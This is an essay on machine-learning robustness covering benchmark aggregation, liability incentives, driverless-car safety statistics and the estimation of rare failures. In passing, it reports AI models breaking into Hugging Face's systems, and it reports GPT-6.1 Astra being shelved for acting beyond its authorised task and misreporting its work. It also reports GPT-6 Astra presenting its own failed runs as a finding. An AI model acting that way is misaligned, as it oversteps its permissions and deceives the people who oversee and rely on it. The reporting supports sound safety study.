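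Salaudeen and Hardt retrained every network on the new data, so their result shows only that a better design stays better when developers can train it for the new setting. Distribution shift is a problem because models are already trained when they are used in a new setting. Even if the ranking of trained models never changed, a hospital would still need to know how often the model it is buying will be wrong about its own patients, because the best of ten models may be too unreliable to use.

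### Why robustness has no single leaderboard

Researchers have built many benchmarks for robustness, but each has to specify a particular kind of shift. One adds blur, fog or noise to photographs, another replaces the photographs with drawings, and WILDS, a well-known collection, includes tests on data from hospitals and countries that were not in the training data. A high score on one is weak evidence that a model will do well on the others, so a team that wins can make a narrower claim than a team that wins on ImageNet.

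Combining the shifts into one score requires a decision about which to include and how much each should count. An i.i.d. test avoids the question, because the dataset already determines how often each kind of input appears. No dataset determines how often a model will meet fog as opposed to a foreign hospital. In an invented example, two models take three tests:

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
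| Fog | 80% | 65% |
| New country | 60% | 58% |
| Sketches | 40% | 54% |
| Average of the three | 60% | 59% |
| Worst of the three | 40% | 54% |

Model A has the higher average, but Model B has the higher worst-case score. Suppose the organisers add a fourth test, on cartoons, and each model gets the same score on it as it did on sketches. Model A's average falls to 55% and Model B's only to about 58%, so B now leads on both measures, although neither model has changed. Ranking models by their worst score avoids having to decide how much weight each test gets, but the result still depends on which tests are included, and one badly made test can decide the ranking.

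Guanhua Zhang and Hardt (2024) found a similar difficulty in existing benchmarks that combine many tasks. They compared the tasks to voters and the models to candidates. The more the tasks disagreed about which model was best, the more the overall ranking shifted after irrelevant changes, such as adding a weak model. A robustness benchmark needs to be diverse to be useful, so it is especially prone to this instability.

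Success also makes a robustness benchmark less useful. Once developers know that the test contains fog, they can add artificial fog to their training images. This is a useful improvement, because their models then do better in fog, but the score no longer measures how the models cope with conditions absent from their training.

### What one average conceals

Averages can mislead even when the data don't shift. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) tested 36 language models from five families on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks to see whether the overall score fairly summarises how a model does on each benchmark's different subjects.

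They began by sorting each benchmark's questions into groups. Instead of using subject labels written by people, they put two questions in the same group if the model's predictions for them were similar. Next they measured the model's accuracy *aᵢ* in each group and compared it with the overall average *μ*. Each group received a weight *pᵢ* that grows with its share of the questions, *wᵢ*, and shrinks quickly as its accuracy moves away from the average:

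*pᵢ* ∝ *wᵢ* × exp(−((*aᵢ* − *μ*)/*b*)²)

The number *b* sets how large a distance must be to count as far, and depends on how spread out the groups' accuracies are. The weights add up to 1. Harmony is the entropy of these weights, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It is 1 if all the groups have equal weight and near 0 if one group has almost all the weight.

Suppose a biology benchmark has 80% of its questions on microbes, 10% on animals and 10% on plants. A model that answers 90% of the microbe questions and half of the others correctly scores 82% on average, but its Harmony is almost exactly 0. If the three subjects were the same size and the model scored 82% on each, its average would be the same but its Harmony would be 1.

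Uzunoğlu and colleagues then removed between 5% and 50% of each benchmark's questions because they were near-duplicates, cutting the most where Harmony was lowest. Accuracy barely changed on benchmarks with high Harmony, such as the reading test BoolQ. On PubMedQA, which asks about medical research, it changed substantially, often by more than chance would explain. Part of a model's score on PubMedQA had therefore depended on how many questions of each kind the builders included.

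Whether larger models performed more evenly depended on the model family. Harmony was lower in the larger Qwen and Llama models but higher in the larger Gemma and OLMo models. After an initial dip, two OLMo models performed more evenly as training continued, while their average accuracy improved only slightly, so the average alone would not have shown most of the change.

Harmony can fail to distinguish small differences between subjects from large ones. Because *b* grows with the spread, three equally large subjects with scores of 82%, 80% and 78% get the same Harmony, about 0.98, as three with scores of 95%, 80% and 65%. Harmony can also be low because the subjects differ in size, even when the scores are even. A model that scores 82% on every subject in the lopsided biology benchmark gets a Harmony of only about 0.58, although its average equals its score on every subject. A list of scores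 by subject, which Uzunoğlu and colleagues also recommend, shows weak spots more clearly. Harmony also covers only the questions in the benchmark, so a high value is not evidence that a model will perform well on data from elsewhere.

### Headline scores in late 2026

Companies still present new models mainly through average scores. The figures in the table below come from OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and two reports on launches in November. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives Anthropic's scores, and *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives OpenAI's.

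| Model | Measure | Result | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Agents' Last Exam (professional work in many steps) | 59.3% | Average |
| GPT-6 Astra | ExploitBench (attacks on known software flaws) | 100% | Average |
| GPT-6 Astra | ExploitBench with flaws from June to August 2026 | 39.0% | Average on newer data |
| GPT-6 Astra | SRE-Bench (working out what a compiled program does) | 88.0% in one attempt, 99.2% within four | Average, then best of repeated runs |
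| GPT-6 Astra | Harmful or unintended outcomes on computer tasks chosen to provoke them | 2.4% | Average failure rate on adversarial tasks |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | FrontierCode 2.0 (code fit to merge into a real project) | 49.1% | Average |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | FrontierSWE v2 (software engineering) | 69.9% | Average |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Agents' Last Exam | 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra | Average |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research workflows) | 9 points above GPT-6 Astra | Average |

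None of these figures is a worst-case score. The failure rate on adversarial tasks comes closest, because OpenAI picked tasks that were likely to go wrong, but it is still an average over those tasks and weights minor and serious failures equally.

The repeated runs on SRE-Bench measure how often at least one of four attempts succeeds. This is useful to someone who can check the answers and keep a good one. Someone who has to rely on every answer needs to know how often all four succeed, which the announcement doesn't report. If every task were equally hard, all four would succeed about 60% of the time. That rate would be higher if the failures were concentrated in a few tasks, but it can't exceed 88%.

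The two ExploitBench results come closest to a test of distribution shift. OpenAI built the second version because models might have seen the older flaws in training. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100% to 39%, and that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so familiarity with the old ones may not explain the whole drop. Astra still ranked above Sol, as Hardt would expect, but a reader who saw only Astra's perfect score would have badly overestimated its success on new flaws.

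Companies also choose the test conditions. OpenAI reports each model's highest score across effort settings, which control how much computation the model spends on a task. More effort doesn't always help. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 did worse on FrontierCode at its maximum setting than at the one below. In the same comparison, Fable ran at its second-highest setting and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at a medium one. Picking the best of several runs favours lucky results, as in the example of the 20 teams.

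### Equal scores, unequal work

Several organisations combine many benchmarks into one index, and these indexes rank different models first. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on their 206 tasks, although they judged it bad at software engineering, one of the 11 fields the tasks cover. They left out fields such as government and real estate because they expected the best models to matter less there. A team with other priorities would have averaged over different tasks.

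The research group Epoch AI also publishes an index, on which Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch's employees do, and people graded the results against the standard they apply to colleagues. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, a 17-point gap that does not appear in the index.

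An earlier round makes the gap harder to interpret. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two companies' previous models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65% in October. They were also close on the index, so the index was a good guide to their relative performance in that round. The October round had only 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). With so few tasks, large differences on three of them can produce a gap of 17 points. All the tasks also came from a single employer.

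The kinds of mistake are more informative than the size of the gap. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones that required judgement. Most benchmarks consist of clearly defined tasks because those are easy to grade automatically. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answers to so short a length that 22% of its runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

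A mistake like that can ruin a piece of research while failing only a few items on the graders' checklist. The percentages are averages over these items, but Epoch's employees have to satisfy all of them. By that standard, none of the six models in November completed any task acceptably, including the one that averaged 82%.

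## Who gains from robustness and who pays for it

With better benchmarks, developers would know how often a model fails on rare inputs, but someone would still have to pay to fix the failures. A company that prevents a rare failure pays for all the work, while much of the benefit may go to people who never bought its product. Academics also often find that robustness work takes more effort and brings less recognition than the alternatives.

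### When prevention pays

Suppose a company's model has a 2% chance each year of causing a serious accident on some rare input, and the accident would do $500 million of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year. For $3 million a year, the company could collect unusual data, test the model on it and retrain, which would cut the chance of an accident by 80%. This would prevent $8 million of expected harm a year, more than it costs, so it is worth doing for society as a whole.

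The company may still lose money by doing it. Let *p* be the yearly chance of the accident, *H* the harm, *r* the fraction of the risk that prevention removes and *C* the yearly cost of prevention. Prevention benefits society if

*r* × *p* × *H* > *C*

The company bears only part of the harm. Let *v*, for visibility, be the chance that someone traces the accident to the model, and let *k* be the share of the harm the company has to pay for if they do. Prevention pays for the company only if

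*v* × *k* × *r* × *p* × *H* > *C*

If *v* is 50% and *k* is 40%, the company bears 20% of the harm. Prevention then saves it $1.6 million a year but costs $3 million. It would have to bear 37.5% of the harm to break even.

| Situation | Chance of tracing (*v*) | Share paid if traced (*k*) | Company's saving per year | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50% | 40% | $1.6 million | −$1.4 million |
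| Every accident traced | 100% | 40% | $3.2 million | +$0.2 million |
| Full liability | 50% | 100% | $4.0 million | +$1.0 million |
| Full liability, accidents hard to trace | 10% | 100% | $0.8 million | −$2.2 million |
| Every accident traced, full liability | 100% | 100% | $8.0 million | +$5.0 million |

Strict liability achieves little if nobody can trace the harm. When a diagnostic model misses tumours at a new hospital, the harm is harder to trace than a car crash because the patients were already ill. Someone would have to compare the hospital's rate of missed tumours with the rate elsewhere to notice that anything was wrong.

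The risk of losing customers can partly replace legal liability as a reason to prevent accidents. If a traced accident also cost the company $200 million in lost sales, prevention would save it another $1.6 million a year in the starting case, just enough to cover the cost of prevention. But small companies may have little to lose. A company with only $50 million can pay for at most a tenth of the harm, so prevention saves it just $0.8 million a year, even if every accident is traced and the company is fully liable.

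Competition raises the cost of prevention. If the extra work delays each release and the company loses $2 million a year in sales to rivals as a result, prevention costs $5 million and is worth the money only in the last row of the table. A rule that made every company do the same work would remove most of that $2 million loss, because the rivals would be late too.

In this model, some failures are not worth preventing. At $9 million, prevention would cost more than the harm it prevented, so skipping it would be the right choice for everyone.

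### Why academics often work on something else

For a researcher, the most immediate drawback of robustness may be a lower score. In 2018 Aleksander Madry and colleagues published what became the standard defence against adversarial examples, which is to construct such examples during training and teach the model to classify them correctly. On CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photographs, their defence raised accuracy under a strong attack from 3.5% to 45.8%. But accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, a loss too large to recover on a leaderboard through careful tuning. Some other ways to make models more robust, such as training on more varied data, can also raise ordinary accuracy, and theorists disagree about when a trade-off is unavoidable.

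The defence also needs more computation. Madry and colleagues took seven steps to construct each adversarial example, so training needed roughly eight times as much. That is practical for small photographs but not for the largest models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. That is more than 160 times the maximum for a small computer science grant from the US National Science Foundation, which paid at most $600,000 over three years.

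Academics can study large models without training them, by downloading open ones or paying to query the others. But companies seldom disclose exactly what their models were trained on, so outsiders can't be sure which inputs differ from the training data. This may help explain why so much academic work on robustness uses small image datasets, where researchers control what the model is trained on.

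The problem with data work is that it earns little credit. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people in India, the United States and several East and West African countries who build AI systems in fields where errors can do serious harm, such as health, conservation and lending. They asked the interviewees how they obtained and handled data, and what went wrong later. They called data the most "under-valued and de-glamorised" part of AI.

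Sambasivan and colleagues used the term "data cascade" for a problem with data that compounds and causes harm later. Of the 53 people they interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45% had experienced two or more in a single project. They traced the most common kind, which about 55% of interviewees reported, to the move from clean training data to the physical world, where a camera lens might be dusty or the lighting might be different. These cascades are cases of distribution shift, and they could take two or three years to appear, almost always after the system was in use. By then the people who had chosen the training data might well have published their results and moved to other projects.

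About a third of the interviewees described cascades caused by conflicting rewards. For instance, developers often relied on nurses or field workers to record data on top of their normal jobs, for little or no extra pay. These workers were best placed to capture unusual cases but had little incentive to do so carefully.

These percentages don't apply to AI projects in general, because the sample was small and Sambasivan and colleagues deliberately looked for people in demanding fields. They also had no comparison group of projects that rewarded data work well, so the study can't show how many of the failures better rewards would have prevented. But the participants had seen known problems go unfixed, and they gave a plausible account of why.

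More recent systems have added to the work of ensuring data quality. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), also based on interviews with practitioners, extends the question from collected data to synthetic data and to labels and judgements produced by other models. Such data are cheap, but a model that generates training examples may leave out rare cases that were missing from its own training data.

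### Will companies supply robustness anyway?

Andrew Critch gave robustness a low neglect score because of what he called "myopic commercial incentives": a company can't roll out a product that breaks whenever conditions change. He thought the desire for sales would be enough to motivate companies, whether or not they cared about safety.

This argument is strongest when the customer suffers from the failure and notices it. A warehouse that buys a robot will find out within days if the robot can't handle a new kind of box. The argument is weaker when the failure harms other people, a distinction Critch himself relied on. In a 2020 interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he said the greatest danger came from externalities, meaning harms to people outside a transaction. He thought industry would not naturally prevent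 those. His confidence about robustness therefore covers failures that lose a company its customers, but a pedestrian hit by someone else's car is closer to the problems he worried about.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Critch's post for a newsletter, disagreed with Critch's ranking of problems by how much work on them would help existential safety. Critch had placed robustness and learning people's preferences at the bottom and governance problems near the top. Shah thought the two of them might still agree about how strong companies' incentives were. If so, they differed mainly about governance, where Shah was more optimistic. His objection is therefore a weak reason to doubt that companies will supply robustness.

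Rohin Shah told AI Impacts in an interview that he expected serious problems to show up before they became catastrophic, and researchers to solve them, because nobody has an incentive to build a system that works against its makers. He thought people would most likely disagree about whether researchers would fix the underlying cause or apply a patch that stops working as systems grow. Patching is tempting when failures are rare. A company that learns its model misread an ambulance can add pictures of ambulances to the training data, which will end the complaint but leave the model just as likely to misread a fire engine.

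He also worried less than most researchers about companies racing each other. Going slightly faster gains a company a little more influence but slightly raises the risk of extinction, which he considered a bad trade for the company itself. That reasoning works for extinction because the company's staff would die too, but it doesn't apply to a misdiagnosis at a distant hospital, where the company bears only a small part of the harm.

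Pushmeet Kohli, who led DeepMind's team on safe and robust AI, argued in an interview that robustness is part of making machine learning work at all, and rejected the idea that safety competes with other goals (Wiblin and Harris, 2019, *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*). Training examples only partly describe what a developer wants, so every developer has to ask whether the model has learned the intended behaviour or just memorised the examples. Kohli considered this the central question of the field.

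He compared safety work, which he said many people see as a tax, to wearing a seat belt on a drive around the world. On a one-kilometre trip, a driver without a belt will almost certainly be fine. But if the chance of a crash is one in 100,000 per kilometre, the chance of crashing at least once in 40,000 kilometres is about 33%, and a driver who wears a belt is more likely to finish. Widely used products resemble the long trip. If 100 million people each ask an assistant one question a day, a one-in-a-million question comes up about 100 times a day.

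The analogy holds only if the person who puts on the seat belt is the one it protects. Pedestrians need something else, such as better brakes, which the driver pays for but which mostly benefit other people. Even though seat belts protect the wearer, only about 14% of Americans wore them in 1983, and use rose steeply only after states began to require them. This fits Adam Gleave's expectation that AI researchers would focus on reliability only under strong commercial or outside pressure.

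Kohli also gave the example of Windows, which crashed constantly in the 1980s and 1990s. After decades of work on testing and verification, people now expect an operating system to fail very rarely. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that a crashed computer stops and shows a blue screen, whereas a machine learning system may keep doing the wrong thing unnoticed. Kohli answered that ordinary software can also go wrong in other ways, for example by never finishing. But people notice when a program never finishes, so this example doesn't address Wiblin's objection about visibility. In the cost model, a drop in visibility can be enough to make prevention unprofitable.

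Kohli thought that safety-critical uses needed careful attention to robustness, but that experiments and demonstrations could do without it. His claim that robustness is part of machine learning is best read as a claim about good engineering. It does not settle whether developers have enough reason to practise it.

### Aviation: visible failures and strict rules

Aviation comes close to the last row of the table. Crashes are public, the victims include the airline's own customers, and investigators recover the flight recorders and publish their findings. Manufacturers can't sell an airliner until regulators certify it. US and European rules require that any failure that could destroy the aircraft be "extremely improbable", which regulators usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. Fatal accidents now happen on fewer than one in a million airline flights.

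The Boeing 737 MAX shows that these incentives also exist outside machine learning. Boeing gave the aircraft conventional software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. The designers had not made the software robust to a false input. It relied on one sensor at a time, and when that sensor failed, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Two aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model at the time and wanted to spare airlines the expense of retraining pilots in simulators.

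Regulators grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States, and the crisis cost Boeing around $20 billion. Adding a second sensor reading would have cost a tiny fraction of that, but Boeing didn't do it because its engineers had badly underestimated the danger. High visibility and heavy liability give a company good reasons to prevent failures it expects, but less reason to prevent failures it thinks won't happen.

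Aviation only partly supports Critch's argument. Airlines do demand safe aircraft, but a regulator can also keep manufacturers' products off the market, so it's hard to separate the effect of demand from that of the rules. Those rules have also kept machine learning out of most functions that a flight depends on. Certification normally requires developers to trace each piece of software to a written requirement, but a neural network learns from examples instead of following a list of requirements. The examples only partly describe what the network should do, which Kohli identified as the basic difficulty. Passengers are safer as a result of the rules, but so far strict regulation has done more to keep machine learning out of aircraft than to make it robust.

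### AI assistants and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

General AI assistants are near the other end of the table. A person who gets a wrong answer about a medicine may never find out, and someone who becomes ill will have trouble proving that the answer was the cause. Courts have had little time to decide how much of the harm an AI company must pay for. But users notice when an assistant is often wrong about everyday things, so companies have good reason to fix common failures.

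Assistants that act on a computer can fail much more visibly. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the attack only a week after it happened. In response to this visible harm to another company, OpenAI paused the training of new models for two weeks, added monitoring and isolated its test environments more strictly. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a big one only on August 28.

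In late September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, because researchers had raised safety concerns during internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what work it had done. No new release date had been reported, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). The decision held back a model that people had expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

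The decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a release for reliability, and the cost model may explain why this one was relatively easy. The failures would have affected paying customers, who might well notice an agent opening apps without permission. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it still had a strong product to sell. The cancellation also came soon after the Hugging Face attack, which makes it hard to distinguish Critch's explanation from Gleave's, since concern for customers and outside pressure would both have led to the same decision.

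The OpenAI case is weaker evidence about rare failures. OpenAI's staff saw the problem in tests, so it must have been fairly common. A model that misbehaved once in ten million tasks would probably have passed.

Competition seems to have mattered less than a simple racing model would predict. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). Yet in August 2026 OpenAI paused some work on its models, within days of Anthropic insisting that it had good enough safeguards not to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. That could push a company toward either speed or caution, since investors want growth but dislike scandals.

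Critch can also cite progress on robustness itself. OpenAI reported that new training techniques had made GPT-6 Astra significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in long tasks. Jailbreaks often endanger people who are not customers, so sales would not obviously reward this improvement. But reporters and outside testers publicise jailbreaks widely, which makes them far more visible than an assistant's mistakes on unusual medical questions.

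### Europe's robustness requirement

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently for as long as they are in use. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in their surroundings, and developers must take measures against adversarial examples and tampering with training data. High-risk systems include many that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or form part of a medical device. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

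Article 15 has had little time to affect anyone's products. Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. It did so partly because standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that developers would use to comply.

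The delay illustrates another of Critch's arguments. He thought lawmakers can usually demand only what looks technically achievable, and that a company can more easily dismiss a demand as impossible if the methods for meeting it are ten years away rather than one. What counts as an "appropriate" level of robustness will depend on what researchers can show is feasible. On this view, academic work on robustness can matter even if no company wants to pay for it, because it gives regulators something to require.

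A general assistant is not a high-risk system by default, so Article 15 would not cover most of the failures described above. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models focus on the most serious risks. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit the EU's code of practice for such models and California's law on frontier AI.

A new European directive on liability for defective products may reach further. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. People who suffer injury or damage to property will be able to claim compensation from the developer without proving negligence. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence, and they will be able to presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. In the cost model, the directive raises both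 the share of the harm that a company pays for and the chance that someone can trace the harm to its product.

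## Why rare failures are hard to measure

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent rare failures, but to decide how much prevention is worth, the company has to know how often its model fails. Ordinary testing can't measure that rate when failures are rare, for an arithmetical reason that would hold even if the test data matched real use perfectly.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on each input independently with probability *p*. The chance that it gets through *n* tests without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can reject any value of *p* that would have made such a clean run unlikely, and by convention "unlikely" means a chance below 5%. The highest failure rate they can't reject therefore satisfies

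(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models answer billions a day. The table applies the rule to a system that answers one billion.

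| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. But testing can easily fail to show that a good model meets the required rate. If developers need to show a failure rate below one in a million, a model whose true rate is half that has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million tests without a failure. A single failure raises the number of tests they need from 3 million to about 4.7 million.

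The rule also holds only if testers recognise every failure. A person who spent one minute on each of 3 million answers would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. An automatic grader is faster, but if it misses half of all failures, the upper limit doubles. If it also wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000, someone has to check 300 false alarms.

### How many miles prove a car safe

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a trial. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

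That is the easiest version of the question because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for two harder versions and for events more common than deaths.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
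| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The hundred cars would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety in terms of deaths, and recommended adding simulation, other kinds of testing and small pilot schemes. They also pointed out that the American death rate, the benchmark for comparison, changes over time and had been 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

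*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates in the billions of miles because they rely on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection is sound. For a fleet 90% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula for the last row gives only about 70 million miles, but even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million, a figure calculated without the approximation.

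### The driverless record in 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, has driven far enough to test the RAND argument. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, adjusting for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

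| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |

The first row implies about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, even though three is a small count. The upper end of the 95% range for a count of three is about nine crashes, which would still be an 85% reduction. The company publishes these figures itself, but it takes the crash data from reports it must file with the federal regulator and uses methods from peer-reviewed papers.

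The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. The fleet's total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and one death would raise it to about 435 million.

The company has also simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a cheap way to study rare events, but it covers only situations in which people have crashed, so it would not reveal mistakes that only the software makes.

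### When the software changes

The rule of three assumes that every trial tests the same system. Waymo's comparison combines miles from all the software versions its cars have used, because each version alone has too few. Combining them is a reasonable way to measure the service's past effect, but it gives weaker evidence about the version now on the road.

A software update can introduce a failure that miles driven before it could not have revealed. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing red lights or has its stop arm out. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because they sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove on too early. The recall notice, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, traces the fault to a release dated 20 August 2025. The software already had a feature that kept the cars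 from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so it sometimes treated a stopped car as blocking a school bus and moved it. The failure came from combining two parts that were already familiar to the engineers.

If every update reset the mileage count to zero, no version would accumulate enough miles. The fleet had driven a little over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), so it covered about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, but the faulty release was in wide use for about two months before it was replaced.

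Discarding all the old evidence after an update would be too pessimistic, since most of a car's behaviour stays the same. If engineers knew that an update could at most double the failure rate, they could keep the old evidence and double the upper limit. But they can't get that guarantee from the rule of three, and the bus fault shows that assuming it would be unsafe.

The repair was hard to verify for the same reason. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the company finished installing it in November 2025, but most of the incidents NHTSA knows of happened afterwards. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

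At least one incident after the repair had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes how a car in Austin stopped for a school bus in January and prompted a remote human assistant to say whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. A failure rate for driverless cars therefore has to include mistakes by the people who assist them, which may become more or less frequent when the staff or their workload changes.

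None of the incidents behind the December recall involved a collision, so the crash comparison doesn't include them. The crash figures can keep improving while the cars still make a dangerous mistake in an uncommon situation.

### When the conditions change

The upper limit also applies only to the distribution that the tests came from. Suppose a model always fails in a situation that makes up one in 10 million test inputs. A run of 3 million tests has a 74% chance of never including it, so the testers will probably conclude that the failure rate is below one in a million. If the model is then deployed where the situation makes up one in 1,000 inputs, its failure rate will be a thousand times that limit.

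If no input becomes more than *k* times as common as it was in testing, the failure rate can't exceed *k* times the rate in testing. This bound is useful when the mix of familiar inputs changes slightly, but it gives no limit when some inputs never occurred in the tested distribution, because *k* is then infinite.

Waymo's crash comparison leaves out freeways, where the company has driven relatively few miles, and the five areas it covers get no appreciable snow. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's cars drove into closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more times on 9 November. Nobody was hurt. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo soon withdrew them from freeways across the country. At the end of November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice, once over the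 closed lanes and once over cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled them to.

Withdrawing the cars from freeways is a way to deal with distribution shift. The company could keep its cars on roads where its evidence still applied, so it didn't have to make the software work in closed lanes. A company that runs its own taxis can do this easily, while the developer of a general assistant has much less control over what people ask.

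### Searching for failures

Testers can search for failures deliberately by writing difficult prompts, using an optimiser to find inputs that produce a bad answer, or fine-tuning a model to see whether it can be made to misbehave. Finding a failure proves that it is possible, and developers can then work on it. But Jones and colleagues point out that search can mislead. It may find failures so rare that no user would ever meet them, or miss common ones because the optimiser got stuck or searched the wrong kind of input.

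A method called importance sampling turns a search into an estimate. The tester draws inputs from a new distribution *q*, chosen to produce more failures, and then corrects for having done so. Where *p*(*x*) is the probability of input *x* in ordinary use, and fail(*x*) is 1 if the model fails on it and 0 otherwise,

failure rate = average, over inputs drawn from *q*, of [ *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) × fail(*x*) ]

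Suppose a chatbot always fails on prompts that contain a certain word, and one prompt in a million contains it. If the tester draws prompts so that half contain the word, half the tests fail. To correct for the oversampling, the tester weights each failure by one in a million divided by one half, or two in a million. Averaging over all the tests then gives the correct failure rate of one in a million, and a few dozen tests are enough to find it.

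Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this idea on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They generated random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. They counted it as a failure when the model predicted one particular word or word fragment next, and chose failures that occurred between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model about 65,000 times. To find the true probabilities, they ran the model about 4.3 billion times for each kind of input.

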